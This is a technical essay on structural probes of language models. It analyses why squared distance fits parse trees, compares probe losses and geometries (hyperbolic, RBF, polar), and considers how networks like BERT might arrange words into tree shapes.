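The smallest exponent that allows an exact embedding of the chef sentence's 11-node tree is between 1.33 and 1.4, since the tree's table of distances fails Schoenberg's test at p = 1.33 and passes at p = 1.4. This minimum is above 1.26, the value for a three-leaf star, because the rest of the tree adds constraints. The published general bounds are far from tight for this tree. Doust and Weston's bound for 11 nodes guarantees an exact embedding only down to p = 1.9999. Li and Weston's bound also accounts for the longest path, which has 8 edges here, and guarantees one down to about 1.985.

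A probe has to use one exponent for all its sentences, but this does not force p = 2 either. Levy-Moore and colleagues state, without proof, that the star needs the largest exponent of all trees with a given number of nodes and equal edges. A star-shaped parse tree for a 50-word sentence would have 49 leaves, and the smallest exponent that embeds it exactly is 1.94. If they are right, p = 1.95 would exactly embed every parse tree of up to 50 words, the length of the longest sentences in Hewitt and Manning's averages.

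The smallest shared exponent is exactly 2 only when trees can grow without limit. Doust and Weston construct a single infinite tree that requires p = 2 by linking the centres of stars with two leaves, three leaves, four leaves and so on. Parse trees don't contain such large stars, since no word has hundreds of dependents, but large stars aren't essential to the result. *Metric trees of generalized roundness one* (Caffarelli, Doust and Weston, 2010) shows that an infinite tree in which every node has two children also requires p = 2.

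The same is true of an endless comb, a chain in which each node has one extra leaf. No node in a comb has more than three links, which is also the maximum in the chef sentence. Limiting the number of links per word would therefore bring the shared exponent below 2 only if sentence length were also limited.

### How badly plain distance fits

Plain distance can still fit a branching tree with some distortion. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (Popescu, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which an embedding has distortion at most D if, after rescaling, every plain distance is between 1 and D times the tree distance. An exact fit has D = 1.

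For a star, the best possible value follows from the limit on how far apart the leaves can be. If the leaves are 1 from the centre, they should be 2 apart, but they can all keep a distance of only √(2k/(k − 1)). The ratio of these two numbers is

√(2(k − 1)/k)

This is 1.15 for a star with three leaves, 1.26 for five and 1.34 for ten. It never exceeds √2 (about 1.41), however many leaves the star has.

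The chef sentence does about as well, even in a flat drawing. Its longest path contains nine words: food–of–out–was–chef–ran–to–store–the. We can place them in this order along a straight line, one unit apart. Of the two remaining words, "The" depends on "chef" and goes one unit above it, while "who" depends on "ran" and goes one unit below it.

All distances along the line are then exact. The worst errors are between words such as "The" and "was", which are 2 steps apart in the tree and 1.41 apart in the drawing, so the distortion is 1.41. The average error over all 55 pairs is about a quarter of a step. Linked words are 1 apart and all other pairs are at least 1.41 apart, so the minimum spanning tree recovers all ten edges, for a UUAS of 100%. For a sentence like this one, a plain-distance probe could therefore find the right tree without any geometric obstacle.

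Distortion does grow without limit for larger trees, but extremely slowly. Bourgain proved in 1986 that the worst cases include the *complete binary tree*, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) states the result as distortion proportional to √(log k), where k is the tree's depth. The number of nodes n roughly doubles with each level, so distortion grows as √(log log n). Popescu credits Matoušek with the matching upper bound: no tree of n nodes needs a distortion greater than a constant times √(log log n).

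We can learn very little from these theorems about sentences of 20 to 40 words. Between those two lengths, √(log log n) rises by only about 9%. In *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate*, Kloeckner (2013) works out the constant in the lower bound. For a complete binary tree of depth k, the bound is √(log₂ k) / (2√2) to leading order. It rules out an exact fit only when it exceeds 1, which requires a depth greater than 256. A complete binary tree that deep has more than 10⁷⁷ nodes, while one with 31 nodes has a depth of 4. For trees the size of a sentence, the small stars inside the tree are a better guide to the unavoidable error than the growth rate.

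### Why 2 is still special

Two is the smallest exponent that fits all trees of every size. It also gives a much simpler arrangement than the exponents around it. Consider two edges on the same path, both pointing along it, with s other edges between them. In a power-p embedding, the dot product of their vectors is

½ [(s + 2)^(2/p) + s^(2/p) − 2(s + 1)^(2/p)]

| Exponent | Neighbouring edges (s = 0) | One edge between (s = 1) | Two edges between (s = 2) |
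|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

At p = 1, every edge points in the same direction. At p = 1.4, edges on a path lean towards a common direction by an amount that depends on how far apart they are in the tree. At p = 3, the path bends back on itself, again by amounts that depend on the separation. Adding a word at p = 1.4 or p = 3 therefore requires giving its edge the correct angle to every edge already in the tree. At p = 2, the new edge can take any direction perpendicular to all the existing edges, whatever the shape of the tree. Coenen and colleagues note that all exponents above 2 also work, but they knew of no comparably simple description for them.

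This simplicity doesn't make squared distance fit finished parse trees any better, because an exact fit at p = 1.95 also has zero error. It could help explain how the word vectors came to be arranged this way, since a rule that only needs a new perpendicular direction for each edge is easier to follow than one that takes the whole tree into account.

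## Does squaring win because of the geometry or because of how the probe is trained?

Taking square roots after training changes none of the reported scores, so squaring can help only by leading training to a different matrix B. One possible reason is that the word vectors already lie close to a Pythagorean embedding, a geometry in which squared distances, but not plain ones, can match the tree distances. The other is that squaring improves training whatever the geometry of the vectors, perhaps by making a good matrix easier to find or by giving more weight to more useful pairs of words.

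### A mismatch that no matrix can repair

Suppose B maps a chain of four words onto an exact Pythagorean embedding. The plain distances from the first word to the others are then about 1, 1.41 and 1.73, while the tree distances are 1, 2 and 3. No constant multiplier can correct this, because the second distance stays 1.41 times the first when it should be twice the first. Multiplying by √2 gives the smallest total error. It puts linked words 1.41 apart, words two steps apart at exactly 2, and the two ends 2.45 apart. The errors over the six pairs then add up to 1.79 steps, compared with zero for squared distance.

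But besides rescaling, B could flatten the three perpendicular edges of this chain onto a single line, which would make the plain distances exactly 1, 2 and 3. However, the same B also has to work for other sentences. A model with 1,024 dimensions has to reuse directions, and two edges that follow each other down a path in one sentence may branch from the same word in another.

Call the two edge vectors e₁ and e₂, perpendicular and of length 1. Where they form a path, its two ends differ by e₁ + e₂. Where they lead from one word to two dependents, the dependents differ by e₁ − e₂. Both pairs of words are 2 steps apart. If B sends the edges to b₁ and b₂, then whatever B is,

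‖b₁ + b₂‖² + ‖b₁ − b₂‖² = 2‖b₁‖² + 2‖b₂‖²

Any two edge vectors x and y satisfy the parallelogram law, |x + y|² + |x − y|² = 2|x|² + 2|y|². Squared distance requires 2 + 2 on each side, so leaving the vectors unchanged is a perfect solution. Plain distance requires edges of length 1 and diagonals of length 2, which gives 8 on the left and 4 on the right, so no linear map can satisfy it. A map that flattened the two edges onto one line would fit the path but place the two dependents at the same point.

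The best compromise for plain distance keeps one edge at length 1 and stretches the other to √3, which makes both diagonals exactly 2 and leaves a total error of 0.73. Both edges are still shorter than the diagonals, so the order is correct and the scores would not drop in this small case. But an unlinked pair is now only 1.15 times as far apart as the pair joined by the longer edge (2 against 1.73), compared with 1.41 times in the undistorted vectors. With real, noisy vectors, this narrower gap makes it more likely that an unlinked pair will end up closer than a linked one. A geometric mismatch could therefore make the probe miss edges, even though recovering the tree doesn't require an exact fit.

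### Squaring makes the problem convex

The case for the training explanation begins with the matrix A = BᵀB. Write δ for the difference hᵢ − hⱼ between two word vectors and d for the plain distance ‖Bδ‖ between the mapped words. Then

d² = δᵀAδ = Σ Aₐᵦ δₐ δᵦ

where the sum runs over all entries of A. The word vectors are fixed, so each entry of A is simply multiplied by a known number. The predicted squared distance is linear in A, and its absolute error is a V-shaped function of a linear quantity. A sum of such functions is *convex*: the average of two matrices never has a larger loss than the average of their two losses. A convex loss has no false bottoms, meaning places where every small change makes things worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. The matrices that A can be are the positive semidefinite ones, and averaging two of these gives another.

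Gradient descent changes B, however, and the loss is not convex in B. For instance, B and −B give identical distances, but their average is the zero matrix, which puts all the words at the same point. If B is square, the loss still has no local minimum worse than the global one. Any small change in A can then come from a small change in B, so such a minimum for B would also be one for A, and A has none. This guarantee doesn't hold when B has only 64 rows, because the average of two matrices of rank 64 can have rank 128. Hewitt and Manning lost almost no accuracy with so few rows, so poor local minima were probably not a serious problem there either.

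Taking the square root removes this convexity. Two linked words have a tree distance of 1. If one matrix puts them at a squared distance of 1 and another puts them at 9, the errors in plain distance are 0 and 2, which average 1. The average of the two matrices gives a squared distance of 5 and a plain distance of about 2.24, so its error is about 1.24, more than that average. In general, the plain-distance loss for a pair is convex in A when the words are too close together and concave when they are too far apart.

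In the last example, stretching e₂ to √3 is one best solution for plain distance, and by symmetry stretching e₁ is another. Halfway between them, both edges have length √2 and the total error is 0.83, higher than the 0.73 at either solution, so each solution sits in its own valley. The valleys are equally deep here, but a small change to the vectors would make one shallower, and gradient descent could stop there. Squared distance has a single valley for the same four pairs, with a minimum error of zero.

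### The weight of near and far pairs

Squaring also changes how strongly each pair of words pulls on B. Let s be 1 if the prediction is too large and −1 if it is too small. The gradients of the error with respect to B are

squared distance: 2s Bδδᵀ

plain distance: s Bδδᵀ / d

The second follows from the first by the chain rule, since d is the square root of d² and differentiating a square root divides by 2d. The size of the matrix Bδδᵀ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is d‖δ‖. The pull of a pair therefore has size 2d‖δ‖ under squared distance and ‖δ‖ under plain distance.

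Under squared distance, two linked words should be at a mapped distance of 1, and two words nine steps apart should be at a mapped distance of 3. If the original vectors are equally far apart in both pairs, training with squared distance gives the distant pair a gradient three times as large as the linked pair's. Training with plain distance gives both pairs gradients of the same size. Differentiating the square also multiplies every gradient by 2, but this hardly matters because Hewitt and Manning trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients. The relative weight of the pairs within a batch does matter.

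The plain-distance gradient is undefined at d = 0, where its formula divides zero by zero. Close to that point, the gradient keeps its size, but its direction depends on how the two words approach each other. This matters in practice because Hewitt and Manning's sum includes each word paired with itself. A program that computes the square root and its derivative without a safeguard can get an undefined number for these pairs, and one such number can ruin the whole matrix.

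Squared distance has the opposite weakness, because its gradient shrinks to zero as d does. If B wrongly maps two words that are far apart in the tree to the same point, that pair's gradient does nothing to separate them, whereas plain distance would push them apart at full strength. So the gradients alone don't favour squaring in every respect.

### The missing comparison

The obvious test is to train B both ways on the same word vectors and compare the scores. No such comparison for parse trees seems to have appeared in print, although one could exist in a little-known reimplementation. Researchers have mostly kept the square from the original probe. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, use plain distance in their equations but add in a footnote that they squared it because Hewitt and Manning had found this worked better. Vigneaux and colleagues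 (2026) still trained on squared distance, as did *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), which also kept the L1 loss.

In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) also print plain distance, this time with no footnote, but their baseline probably used squared distance. They remark that the ordinary probe's gradient grows with distance, which fits the squared version and not the equation as printed.

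*Deep Squared Euclidean Approximation to the Levenshtein Distance for DNA Storage* (2022) compared squared distance with other distances on a different problem. It trained neural networks to give DNA sequences vectors whose distances approximate edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Squared distance did best, city-block distance came second and plain distance was worst.

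The paper's explanation resembles the Pythagorean construction. If each edit adds one independent random component to the difference between two vectors, the expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of edits, while plain distance grows roughly as the square root of that number. City-block distance also beat plain distance, which this assumption did not predict. The paper speculates that the networks had learned to align the differences with the coordinate axes, which is also the condition under which city-block distance fits a Pythagorean embedding.

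This result makes the geometric explanation more plausible, but it doesn't carry over directly to structural probes. Training could move those networks' vectors into whatever arrangement the distance function favoured, whereas the language model's vectors stay fixed while a structural probe is trained. Changing the distance function in the DNA experiment also changed the gradients, so either explanation could account for that result too.

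### The same matrix under a different loss

An experiment by Hall Maudslay and colleagues helps show how much training alone can change the scores. They kept the matrix B but replaced the loss with the structured perceptron loss from the parsing literature. This loss is the sum of the predicted distances along the true tree's edges minus the same sum for the current minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees agree. B only has to place linked words close together and the rest far apart, without capturing whether two unlinked words are 3 or 10 steps apart.

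Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested both versions on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The perceptron recovered more edges in seven of them, and led by 11.1 UUAS points in English. The structural probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. When they recomputed the distances by counting steps in each predicted tree, the average difference in correlation fell to 0.0006. Both probes had the same number of adjustable entries, so changing the loss can raise UUAS by more than ten points without changing the word vectors or the kind of map.

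White and colleagues changed the distance function instead. They replaced the dot product behind the probe's distance with other *kernels*, functions that measure how similar two vectors are. The one that worked was the radial basis function, or RBF, which turns the squared distance d² into

2 − 2 exp(−d²/2σ²)

where σ is a constant. For nearby words this is almost proportional to d², but it levels off below 2 however far apart the words are. Again on the last layer of multilingual BERT, they obtained these scores:

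| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF formula always increases with d, so for any given B it ranks the word pairs exactly as ordinary distance does. Someone could take the matrix from the English RBF probe, go back to plain or squared distance, and recover the same trees with the same UUAS. This undermines White and colleagues' conclusion that BERT encodes part of its syntax non-linearly, though they also point to a resemblance between the RBF kernel and BERT's attention mechanism. An equally good linear map was available, but ordinary training did not find it. The gain comes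 from finding a better B, and some of it may be due to the regularization that White and colleagues added, a penalty that keeps the matrix small or of low rank.

Under this formula, the RBF distance never reaches 2, but unlinked words have a tree distance of 2 or more, so training always pushes them apart, though less strongly as they separate. In effect, the RBF probe also learns "near" and "far". It can't reproduce long tree distances, but it still recovers more edges in all six languages. Its loss isn't convex in A either. So a good UUAS requires neither an exact match nor convexity.

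These results are hard to reconcile with any explanation based on the weight of the pairs. The perceptron and the RBF kernel both recover more edges by giving distant words less weight. Plain distance also gives distant words less relative weight than squared distance does, though the shift is much milder. If weighting were the only factor, plain distance should recover more edges, but Hewitt and Manning reported that it did worse. Perhaps their "better" referred to the correlation or the exact distances. If it did refer to edges, something else must outweigh the effect of weighting, and the geometric mismatch is a good candidate. B may have to distort the short distances to reach the long ones that plain distance requires, whereas the RBF loss doesn't require B to reach them.

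Later work on kernels is harder to interpret. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probes because they found the description of how to compute the distances unclear. They built their own version, which applies the RBF to each mapped vector before subtracting. This transforms the space nonlinearly, so the argument from order no longer applies. On the last layer, UUAS rose from 66.65 to 69.71 for BERT-base and from 60.10 to 60.77 for BERT-large. Their printed formula reduces each word to a single number, which can encode very little of a tree, so their program probably applies the RBF to each coordinate separately.

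### Hyperbolic distance

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes a larger change by measuring distances in hyperbolic space. In this curved space, volume grows exponentially with radius, as the number of nodes in a full tree does with depth. The probe multiplies each word vector by a matrix to get 64 numbers, maps the result into a hyperbolic space called the Poincaré ball, and applies a second matrix there. Training fits the squared hyperbolic distance to the tree distance with the same L1 loss.

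With the hyperbolic probe, UUAS rose from 81.7 to 85.9 on BERT-large's layer 16, from 79.8 to 83.7 on BERT-base's layer 7 and from 77.0 to 79.8 on ELMo's layer 1. Distance correlations also rose, from 0.87 to 0.90 for BERT-large. The gains were greatest for long sentences and for grammatical links that tend to span many words. The hyperbolic probe had about 70,000 trainable parameters, while the square matrix used to get the Euclidean score for BERT-large had more than a million.

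Chen and colleagues tested whether the new probe was simply a better parser. It scored lower than the Euclidean probe both on ELMo's layer 0 (25.8 against 26.8) and on vectors that carry only word order (45.7 against 48.9). These results are only partly reassuring, because those vectors contain no information about the rest of the sentence, and a probe that handles each word separately can't add any, however flexible it is. The untrained random network is a harder control because it does mix in context. A more flexible probe might extract more from it than the Euclidean probe did, but Chen and colleagues don't report a score on that network.

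Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature of the space. The best value was close to −1, and the scores approached those of the Euclidean probe as they flattened the space. The shape of the space therefore affects the result, but changing the curvature also changes the gradients, so this experiment does not separate geometry from training either. They say that one cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic space is hyperbolic.

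Their reason for trying hyperbolic space was that Euclidean space has "intrinsic difficulties for modeling trees". This is true for plain distance, and adding dimensions does not remove the problem. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example from image classification, where training aimed to make plain distances between classes follow a tree of labels. Even when the training objective covered the entire tree, the distance between the broad classes "transportation" and "animal" remained far from its target.

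Chen and colleagues' Euclidean probe, however, uses squared distance, and the difficulty of fitting a tree then depends on the number of dimensions. A complete binary tree of depth 4, for example, has 31 nodes. Under squared distance, every node must lie within √4 = 2 of the root, and any two nodes must be at least 1 apart. At most 25 points in a plane can meet both conditions, because discs of radius ½ around them must not overlap and must fit inside a disc of radius 2.5, which has 25 times the area of a small one. The 31 nodes therefore cannot fit. Plain distance would allow a radius of 4, so squaring makes the crowding in a plane worse.

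The same tree fits exactly in 30 dimensions, and 64 are enough for almost any sentence, so crowding is not a problem for a Euclidean probe of the size Chen and colleagues used. Their results partly agree with this. The hyperbolic probe's advantage is largest with few dimensions, as the crowding argument predicts. But it keeps an advantage at 64 dimensions, where adding more no longer improves either probe, so lack of room cannot explain the remaining advantage. More likely, either the actual word vectors depart from the Pythagorean shape in a way that the curvature of hyperbolic space partly corrects, or hyperbolic distance leads to better training.

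An appendix to the same paper has some evidence of such a departure. In the ideal arrangement, one matrix could match both distance and depth. When Chen and colleagues trained a single Euclidean probe on both, UUAS for BERT-base fell from 79.8 to 73.8 and the share of correctly identified roots fell from 88.0% to 83.3%. The sentences could still have nearly the right shapes if only the position of the root varies.

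### How to separate the two explanations

Comparing squared and plain distance directly would show how large the effect is, but not what causes it, since the switch changes the ideal arrangement and the training problem together. One can change them separately by also transforming the tree distance T:

| Ideal arrangement | Training on squared distance | Training on plain distance |
|---|---|---|
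| Pythagorean | Fit d² to T | Fit d to √T |
| Plain distance equal to tree distance | Fit d² to T² | Fit d to T |

The upper left cell is Hewitt and Manning's probe, and the lower right cell is the plain-distance version they rejected. If the geometry is responsible, both probes in the upper row should do well and both in the lower row should do badly. If convexity is responsible, the left column should beat the right.

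The weight given to each pair needs a separate control. Because T − d² equals (√T − d)(√T + d), the errors of the two probes in the upper row differ near the correct answer only by a factor of about 2√T, so the squared probe gives distant pairs more weight. Dividing each pair's error by 2√T in the upper left cell, and by 2T in the lower left, would equalize the weights. The divisors are fixed, so the losses on the left stay convex in A. Running the experiment with and without them would show how much the weighting contributes.

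Two more experiments would be easy to add. The first is to train the plain-distance probe starting from the matrix that squared distance found. If the loss ends up lower than from a random start, gradient descent had been getting stuck. The second is to test the geometry further by trying exponents such as 1.5 and 3. If the vectors are nearly Pythagorean, performance should peak close to 2, although many other exponents can also fit a sentence's tree exactly when the points are free to move. Each run should be scored on UUAS, the correlation and the average error in steps, since squaring may improve one of them and not the others.

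## How could a network arrive at this arrangement without being shown trees?

BERT and ELMo learn to predict words without being shown parse trees, so any tree shape in their word vectors has to arise as a by-product. The exact construction requires all of a sentence's edges to be perpendicular to each other. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a network can approximate this construction by placing each word using only the position of its parent (the word it depends on) and a random vector specific to that word.

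### The random branch embedding and its error

Coenen and colleagues call the result a *random branch embedding*. It is built like the exact embedding, except that the vector added to the parent's position is random. The d coordinates of that vector are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so its squared length is 1 on average. The dot product of two such vectors is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The angle between them is therefore typically within about 7 degrees of a right angle in 64 dimensions, and within about 2 degrees in 1,024.

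To find the error this causes, take two words joined by a path of m edges. As in the exact construction, their positions differ by the sum of the m edge vectors on the path, some with a minus sign. Each coordinate of this sum is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance m/d, and its square has mean m/d and variance 2(m/d)². The squared distance adds up d of these squares, so

mean = d × m/d = m

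variance = d × 2(m/d)² = 2m²/d

standard deviation = m√(2/d)

The average squared distance between two words' vectors equals their tree distance. The typical error is 18% of the tree distance in 64 dimensions and 4% in 1,024, however far apart the words are in the tree.

Coenen and colleagues print a different standard deviation, √(m/2k), and do not define k. Their proof reaches the same Gaussian distribution for the difference between two positions, so the slip is in the last step. If k stands for the number of dimensions, the printed value is too small by a factor of 2√m:

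| Tree distance | Correct, 64 dimensions | Printed, k = 64 | Correct, 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 1.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The printed expression wrongly implies that the errors of many edges partly average out, which would make long distances relatively more accurate than short ones. The errors don't average out because squaring the sum brings in the dot product of every pair of edges, and the number of pairs grows roughly as m². Departures from right angles between edges contribute 2m(m − 1)/d to the variance, while the edges' random lengths contribute 2m/d. For "store" and "food", which are 7 steps apart, these departures account for six-sevenths of the variance.

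Errors of this size hardly affect the recovered tree. Suppose two edges, a and b, join three words in a row. The minimum spanning tree is wrong here only if the two end words are closer together than one of the linked pairs, for example if ‖a + b‖² is less than ‖a‖². This requires a dot product between a and b below about −½, which is four standard deviations from zero in 64 dimensions. A random branch embedding of that size would therefore have a UUAS close to 100%.

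The typical error does not depend on the number of words in the sentence. Placing a 100-word sentence exactly requires 99 dimensions, but using random vectors for the branches can place it in 64 with the same typical error of 18%.

### Placing each word with local information

The words can take their places in any order. Suppose every word starts at a random position, and every word except the root has its own fixed random vector. The root stays where it is. In each round, every other word moves some or all of the way towards its parent's current position plus its own vector. This rule uses no information about a word's siblings, its more distant ancestors or the overall shape of the tree.

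If the words move all the way, the root's direct dependents reach their final positions in the first round, and their dependents follow in the second. The deepest word in the chef sentence, the article before "store", is five edges below "was", so five rounds are enough. If the words move only part of the way, they approach the same arrangement gradually.

BERT-base has 12 layers, and each one updates all the words at once, so there are enough layers for such a process. A layer could carry out one round of the rule through *attention*, which adds to each word's vector a weighted mix of information from other words. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which compute these weights independently. A head would have to find each word's parent and copy the part of the parent's vector that encodes the parent's position. The layer would then have to combine this with the word's own random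 vector. Finding the parent is the hard part, and the rule does not include a way to do it. Coenen and colleagues prove that random branches give nearly the right distances, but do not test whether BERT computes positions this way.

The random vector could come partly from the word's identity, since BERT starts from a stored vector for each word or piece of a word. The model would also have to mix in something else, such as the word's place in the sentence, because a word can appear more than once. The chef sentence contains "the" twice, and the path between the two articles, The–chef–ran–to–store–the, has 5 edges. If both articles added the same vector, the two copies would cancel and the squared distance would be 3 instead of 5.

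### Grammatical relations have preferred directions

The problem with the two articles is more general, because both depend on their nouns through the same grammatical relation. In actual models, the edges from nouns to their articles resemble one another, though nothing in a random branch embedding would make them do so.

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes on a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. They recovered trees in all 11 languages they tried, with an average UUAS of 76.8%, compared with 52.9% for an untrained network with the same architecture. To examine the edges directly, they then subtracted each dependent word's mapped vector from its parent's. The probe had been trained only on distances, without the names of the relations.

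They plotted 100,000 of these difference vectors with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The vectors formed clusters that largely agreed with the relations in Universal Dependencies, a standard scheme for labelling parse trees. Links of the same kind from different languages fell into the same cluster. Subjects separated from objects, and definite articles from indefinite ones.

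Some clusters reflected word order more than grammar. Adjectives before and after the noun formed separate groups, although linguists give both the same label. Phrases such as "in the morning" tended to cluster with subjects if they came near the beginning of a sentence and with objects if they came later. The untrained network's clusters mostly reflected particular words, such as "for" in English and "pour" in French.

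These plots show that edges of the same relation are often neighbours, but not how closely they line up, because t-SNE distorts angles and longer distances. When Chi and colleagues plotted the same kind of vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions of greatest variation, they saw no significant trends. If the edges of each relation closely followed their own direction, the most common relations should have stood out in that plot. Edges of the same relation therefore probably share only a modest component in the structural probe's space, though this judgement is based on plots.

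Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a probe to find relation-specific directions. Their *polar probe* is also a single linear map. Its loss combines the structural probe's error in squared distance with an angular term, which compares pairs of edges by *cosine similarity* (1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular). Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for two edges of the same relation and towards 0 for edges of different relations. The angular term has ten times the weight of the distance term.

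They tested how well the angle between two edges indicates whether they have the same relation. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random pair of edges with the same relation has a higher cosine than a random pair with different relations. Guessing would give 50%.

| Vectors | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95 |
| Language model's own vectors, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50 |

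The polar probe scored 50% on the untrained model, so it cannot create relation-specific directions that are missing from the model's vectors. The polar probe also recovered as many edges as the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues then combined the distances and angles to predict which words are linked, in which direction and by which relation. At layer 16, the polar probe got all three right for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 60.6% in Mistral-7B and 62.9% in Llama-2-7B.

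### How shared directions distort squared distance

The Pythagorean shape requires edges to be perpendicular, but edges of the same relation are not perpendicular if they partly share a direction. Suppose every edge has length 1, and edges of one relation have a fraction s of their squared length in a common direction. The rest of each edge is random and perpendicular to everything else. If two such edges both point from parent to dependent, their dot product is s.

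In "wants to try to leave", the verb "try" depends on "wants" and "leave" depends on "try", both through the same relation. The two edges, a and b, form a chain. In "big old house", both adjectives depend on "house", so they are siblings. The squared distances between the end words are

chain: ‖a + b‖² = 2 + 2s

siblings: ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2s

The tree distance is 2 for both the chain and the siblings, but with s = 0.3 their squared distances would be 2.6 and 1.4, respectively. No rescaling can correct this, since one distance is too long and the other too short.

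The edges don't have to touch for this to happen. Two edges of the same relation anywhere on a path add 2s to the squared distance if the path runs down both or up both, and subtract 2s if it runs up one and down the other. The path between the two articles in the chef sentence goes up one article's edge and down the other's, so the squared distance between them is 5 − 2s. When s is 1, the squared distance is 3, as we found for two articles with identical vectors.

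The polar probe's training pushes edges of different relations towards right angles, so these edges cause no conflict between the two parts of its loss. The two parts conflict only when a relation occurs more than once in a sentence.

A perfect result on the angular part would require s = 1, which would put two adjectives on the same noun at the same point. The squared distance between the ends of a chain of m edges would be m + m(m − 1)s = m², so the plain distance would equal the tree distance. At this limit, relation-specific directions therefore place the chain on a straight line, where plain distance works, but they fail at branches for the same reason that plain distance does.

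This limit affects other structures too. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues extended the method to relations such as family ties and positions on a grid. Three sisters, for example, are all siblings of one another, so no single direction can lead from each sister to the other two. The researchers therefore gave "sibling of" no direction of its own and used it only when training the distances.

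A structural probe can avoid this conflict. If its matrix B removes the common direction, each edge keeps only its own part, with squared length 1 − s, and all the edges become perpendicular. Rescaling then restores the correct squared distances. The treebank has about forty relations, so B could remove one direction for each and still keep most of the model's 768 or 1,024 dimensions. However, rescaling also enlarges any random error in the remaining dimensions. With s = 0.5, the squared size of that error would double.

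This could explain an odd result in the AUC table, where the structural probe separates relations less well than the model's untransformed vectors do. Training on squared distance favors a B that suppresses directions shared by edges of the same relation. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the untransformed vectors' high score to the clusters that nouns, verbs and other word classes already form. Both explanations may be right. The clusters that Chi and colleagues found show that B does not suppress the shared directions completely.

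None of these results gives a value for s. Diego-Simón and colleagues show the cosines as a colour map without numbers, and an AUC depends on the cosines' spread as well as their average. If the cosines for same-relation pairs and for other pairs are normally distributed with means of s and 0 and the same standard deviation, an AUC of 95% requires s to be about 2.3 times that standard deviation. Either an s of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.09 or an s of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.34 would produce it.

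The polar probe's UUAS does not narrow this range much. Siblings with the same relation are at a squared distance of 2 − 2s, so they are farther apart than linked words when s is below ½. Above that value, the spanning tree would start to link the two adjectives in "big old house" to each other, but most word pairs would be unaffected.

The common directions may help in practice. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tested controlled sentences in which adverbs separated the subject from its verb. As the gap widened, the polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe. The paper suggests that the polar probe relies less on how close words are in the sentence because it also learns the relations between them.

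One could measure s directly by averaging the cosines between same-relation edges in the structural probe's space. Comparing chains with siblings would check the result, since their squared distances should differ by 4s.

### The order in which layers build the tree

If each layer applied the local rule once, links near the root would settle first, because a word reaches its final position only after its parent does. BERT seems to build its trees in the opposite order, starting with the links farthest from the root.

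Someya and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, trained probes at every layer of BERT-base and BERT-large on 40,000 simple sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The concert caused a major stir". Each probe received a weighted average of the word vectors from all layers up to its own. They scored the links between the main verb and its direct dependents separately from those inside phrases such as "a major stir". For each group of links, they calculated an *expected layer*, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer raises UUAS.

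The links to the main verb had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types studied, in both models. BERT therefore appears to assemble phrases first and connect them to the verb later. In GPT-2, both kinds of link emerged at about the same layers.

This doesn't rule out the local rule, because a layer can use a parent's position only after the model has identified the parent. An article's noun is usually close by and easy to find, while a verb may be far from its subject. But when a later layer attaches a phrase to the verb, every word in the phrase has to shift by the same vector. Under the local rule, that shift would pass down the phrase one level per layer. Someya and colleagues tracked which edges the probe recovered, so we can't tell from their results whether this shift happens.

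Someya and colleagues also looked at whether the order matters for grammar. BERT-base gave the grammatical version of a sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large did so in 983. In the failures, BERT-base tended to connect the verb too early and BERT-large too late. They conclude that there is a best range of layers for this step, but the evidence is weak because there were only 16 and 17 failures and the two models showed opposite patterns.

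### Does attention copy a parent's position?

Attention weights contain information about which words are linked. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, so each ordered pair of words has 144 weights. Coenen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these weights, using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and it distinguished the two with 85.8% accuracy. A second classifier chose the correct relation out of 30 for 71.9% of linked pairs.

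Some attention heads also specialise in syntax. Vigneaux and colleagues point out that most of the syntactic heads other researchers had found in BERT attend from a word to its parent, which is the direction the local rule needs. They also found that structural probes do worse on relations whose parent words are more varied. They conjecture that attention locates such parents less reliably and so encodes the link less well in the geometry, but their data do not show that attention causes the correlation.

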